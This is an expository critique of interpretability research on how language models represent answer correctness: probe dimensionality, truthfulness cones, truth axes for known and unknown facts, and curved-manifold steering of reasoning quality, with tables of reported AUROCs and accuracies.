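*The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, measures how many dimensions correctness takes up. The first version covers nine models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers recorded hidden states at the end of right and wrong answers to the questions in TruthfulQA. They then used partial least squares (PLS), which finds a series of directions that vary as closely as possible with the labels, and trained a linear classifier on the first one, two, three or more of them. These are some of the AUROCs on questions left out of training:

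| Model | 1 direction | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.878 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 |

All nine models peaked somewhere between 3 and 8 directions, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal occupies that many dimensions.

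This doesn't mean that correctness has three to eight directions of its own, because a linear classifier combines all its directions into one weight vector and takes one dot product. The table therefore compares ways of choosing a single direction. With two labels, the first PLS direction is the difference in means, once each number in the hidden state is rescaled to have the same spread. The later directions let the classifier correct for other variation. For example, a probe might use a topic axis to adjust for one topic's higher baseline. The drop at 32 directions looks like ordinary overfitting.

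To test for more complicated shapes, the researchers gave several other classifiers the first eight PLS directions. In Qwen2 7B, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.885, the nearest-average rule 0.891, the nearest-neighbour classifier 0.875, and a classifier that can draw curved boundaries 0.878. The pattern was similar in the other models. If correct answers formed several separate clusters, the nearest-neighbour classifier should have had an advantage.

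These tests could have missed curved structure, because PLS keeps only directions linearly related to the labels. If wrong answers surrounded right ones in a ring, for instance, the two groups could have the same average, and PLS would find no direction that separates them.

Nor is the success of the nearest-average rule evidence for a region. It shows that the difference between the averages accounts for most of the separation, and that the shapes of the two groups add little. The score does treat the groups slightly like regions, though, because it uses plain distances instead of squared ones:

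c = σ(d₋ − d₊), where d₋ − d₊ = (d₋² − d₊²) / (d₋ + d₊)

Here d₊ and d₋ are the distances to the correct and incorrect averages. The numerator is the linear score from before, and the denominator moves c closer to one half for answers far from both averages. With a threshold of one half, c gives the same verdicts as the linear score, but it can rank answers slightly differently.

The rule also needs fairly few labels. On GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 examples of each class, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. The paper describes 0.69 as 89 percent of the performance with all the data. But guessing gives 0.5, so the improvement over guessing is only about 70 percent of the improvement with all the data.

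The unsteered model got 56 percent of the questions wrong. Steering along the probe's direction toward correctness lowered this to 52 percent, and steering equally far the other way raised it to 63 percent, so most of the effect came from making the model worse. The total change was 10.9 percentage points, compared with 9.1 in the later experiment on Qwen2-7B. Steering along random directions raised the error rate by 1.8 points on average, which was not distinguishable from no effect.

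In Qwen2-7B, probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred better to other datasets when they used only five PLS directions, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.14 higher than probes on the full hidden state. Much of what the full probe learns is therefore specific to TruthfulQA.

On HaluEval, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source, AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the ranking was mostly reversed, so in at least one model the direction reflects something that goes with right answers in TruthfulQA and with wrong ones in HaluEval. Cho and colleagues instead take the HaluEval results to mean that the signal is specific to factual questions.

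### A cone of truth directions

A model might also have several directions that each control its verdict. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for such directions in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They borrowed their method from Wollschläger and colleagues, who had used it to study refusal. (Yu and Bulusu's team is not the one behind the answer-basin hypothesis.)

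Take k vectors v₁, …, v_k of length one, all at right angles. The cone they span contains every combination

λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

except zero itself. With one vector, the cone is a single direction. With two, it is the quarter of a plane between them, including the halfway direction (v₁ + v₂)/√2. The definition leaves out negative multiples because those should push toward "false".

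The researchers showed each model simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for "Yes" if the statement was true and "No" if it wasn't. They then searched for vectors by gradient descent, with three goals:

- Adding the vector to the hidden states for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Projecting it out of the hidden states for a true statement makes the model answer "No".
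- The model's replies to ordinary instructions hardly change.

To test a cone, they drew 64 random directions from inside it, projected each one out, and counted how often a correct answer became incorrect. The table gives the average in percent:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
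| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models each have a cone of at least five dimensions that controls truthfulness. They also write that adding dimensions generally improves the models' response to steering, but no model in their table does better with a larger cone than with one direction.

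The near-perfect scores mean that removing almost any direction in the cone reversed the model's answer. This is odd if the directions carry truth independently, because projecting one out should leave the others in place, and the model could still use those to answer correctly.

A simpler explanation is that the vectors control the answer "Yes". The projection goals and tests concern true statements, so a vector would get a perfect score if removing it made the model say "No" to everything. Training never required a vector to produce "No" as the true answer. Asking whether each statement is false would add that requirement. A truth vector should then make "No" more likely, while a "Yes" vector would still make "Yes" more likely.

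The cone directions were also nearly at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the first had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the others had similarities below 10⁻⁸. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of further structure at right angles to the usual truth direction. But even random vectors are rarely that close to a right angle. This suggests that the search procedure forced these other vectors to be at right angles to the difference in means, so the angles aren't a finding about the model.

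The method didn't find a cone for sentiment or toxicity, although for toxicity the researchers also lacked a working direction to start from. These failures make it less likely that gradient descent would find a cone for whatever concept it is given, but they don't show whether the cones it did find represent truth or agreement.

### Facts the model doesn't know

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) proposes that the number of dimensions depends on what a model knows. The paper is by one independent researcher and covers 14 small models, with about 3 billion parameters or fewer.

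Vicidomini takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts the hidden state at one statement's full stop from the hidden state at the other's. The axis is the direction along which these differences have the largest total squared length. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference but leaves the square unchanged. The method therefore requires the statements to be paired, but it needs truth labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true".

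The table compares this axis with a logistic-regression probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The CounterFact dataset includes many obscure facts, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure, and the model correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample.

| Statements | AUROC of the axis | AUROC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
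| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini's explanation is that most of a known fact's truth content lies along one direction, while the signal for an unknown fact is spread over many. The large gap for the mixture would then arise because one axis has to fit different kinds of material.

However, a logistic-regression probe is also a single direction, so the gap is between two single directions, the one along which pairs differ most and the one that best separates true from false. These can differ even in two dimensions. Suppose the true-minus-false differences for two pairs are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The total squared length is 2 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so the method picks the second, which ranks one pair correctly and the other backwards. The difference in means, (1, 0), ranks both correctly. If a model's signal for truth is weak on unfamiliar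 facts, other differences within the pairs could easily outweigh it and determine which direction the method picks.

Vicidomini's own test with negation shows the problem. The formula of Bürger and colleagues uses two vectors, a general truth direction g and a direction p that reverses under negation. Under this formula, if g and p are at right angles and half the pairs are negated, the method picks whichever is longer. On a mixed set of pairs, the axis had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with p and only 0.157 with g. As in earlier studies, an axis fitted only to affirmative statements failed on negated ones, with an AUROC of 0.079.

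How many dimensions truth appears to have depends on the sentences tested. When Bürger and colleagues used only affirmative statements, one principal component explained about 60 percent of the truth-related variance. They needed a second direction only for negation.

Across the other models, the gap is only weakly linked to the share of known facts. Vicidomini reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as that share rises. This holds for the two Llama models and roughly for Qwen, but the Granite model with the larger share of known facts had a slightly larger gap than the other (0.150 against 0.144). The two versions of Gemma 2 2B contradict the pattern more strongly. The instruction-tuned version had a slightly smaller share of known facts than the base version (34 against 36 percent), but its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). The probe did about equally well on both,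 so tuning seems to have changed how the information lies relative to the axis, but not how much information there is.

The choice of token matters even more. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth looked nearly one-dimensional in every model when measured at that token.

Several other attempts to find more structure failed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a second direction or the positions from all the other layers changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. True and false statements also didn't form distinct clusters, because the distance between their averages was smaller than the typical spread within each group. These results fit a displacement between true and false statements better than two separate regions.

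Vicidomini also fitted a separate axis for each of 33 categories of fact in CounterFact, such as citizenship, continent and official language. The axes differed, but pairs of categories with similar axes in one model tended to have similar axes in the others. The average correlation between two models' patterns of similarity was about 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. This is some of the better evidence for several related truth directions, and it agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding that some truth directions are more general than others.

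The truth direction also changes from layer to layer, even for one model and one set of facts. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention step and a feed-forward network to the hidden state. When Vicidomini switched off the feed-forward networks in the three layers after the one where the axis worked best, a newly fitted axis performed better in all nine models tested. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the new axis raised AUROC from 0.712 to 0.815, while the axis fitted before the change reached only 0.757.

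### Features that follow a curve

A single direction can't fully represent some features. In 2024, Engels and colleagues showed that language models can represent the days of the week on a circle. Some of the days are then hard to tell apart along any one direction, and the same would be true of points on the periodic path for progress in reasoning.

A straight push also cuts across the circle. With seven days evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is cos(3π/7) ≈ 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so it hardly represents any of them. A path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

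*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. Moving the model's hidden state in a straight line from one car position to another produced in-between images where the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous. When the hidden state instead followed the curve on which hidden states normally lie, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

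*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn such routes in language models. The method trains a neural network to map hidden states to new coordinates, so that the straight-line distance between two states matches either how far apart they are along the data or how much the model's outputs differ. A straight line in these coordinates becomes a curve in latent space. The paper doesn't claim that a smooth curved surface exists in the model, since its data cover only a few hundred facts per task, each in about 21 wordings.

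A curved route matters most when a property has intermediate values in a natural order, like days or positions on a hill. An answer is either right or wrong, with no values in between, so these results don't directly count against a correctness direction. Properties that come in degrees, such as the progress or quality of reasoning, are better candidates for a curved route.

### Climbing toward good reasoning

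In *GeoSteer*, Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026) apply this idea to reasoning quality. They had the language model gpt-oss-20b write good and flawed solutions to GSM8K word problems and rate each partial solution from 0 to 1 for consistency and correctness. They then fed the solutions to four Qwen3 models and recorded the hidden state at the end of every step.

For each model, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each hidden state h into a shorter list of numbers f(h) from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Another network, R, learned to predict the quality score from the compressed version. To steer, they move each hidden state in the direction that raises the predicted quality fastest:

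h′ = h + β ∇R(f(h)) / ‖∇R(f(h))‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to h, and β sets the length of the push. If f and R were both linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would add one fixed vector. Because they are curved, the direction depends on where the hidden state is.

The method follows the learned surface less closely than its description suggests. Each push is a straight step of length β, and nothing in the formula keeps the result on the surface. Steering doesn't use the autoencoder's second half, which turns compressed states back into hidden states.

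Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, changed little except in the smallest model:

| Model | Unsteered | β = 10 | β = 150 | β = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.3 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

Kazama and colleagues report an average gain of 0.9 points, which is about what one gets by choosing the best strength for each model after seeing the results. With the same strength for all four models, the best average gain was 0.1 points. Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a statistically significant improvement.

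GPT-4o also compared the steered and unsteered solutions. At β = 150, it chose the 8-billion model's steered solution on 8.0 percent of problems and the unsteered one on 1.5 percent, and rated the rest as ties. For the smallest model at that strength, it chose the unsteered solution more often than the steered one. The judge's instructions gave top priority to a correct final answer and also favoured concise solutions, so its choices don't measure coherence alone.

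The predicted quality doesn't seem to measure correctness either. On average, its scores rose and levelled off in much the same way whether a solution ended in a right or a wrong answer. Kazama and colleagues conclude that it mainly captures whether each step is locally coherent. They describe solutions that scored well throughout but failed because of a small arithmetic mistake at the end. If the method has found a region, it is a region of locally coherent reasoning, which can include solutions with right or wrong answers.

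The experiment compared the method only with unsteered models, so it can't show whether the method beats a straight shift. A suitable baseline would be the difference in means between the same good and flawed solutions, scaled to length β. If that fixed vector gave the same results, the curved surface would be unnecessary.
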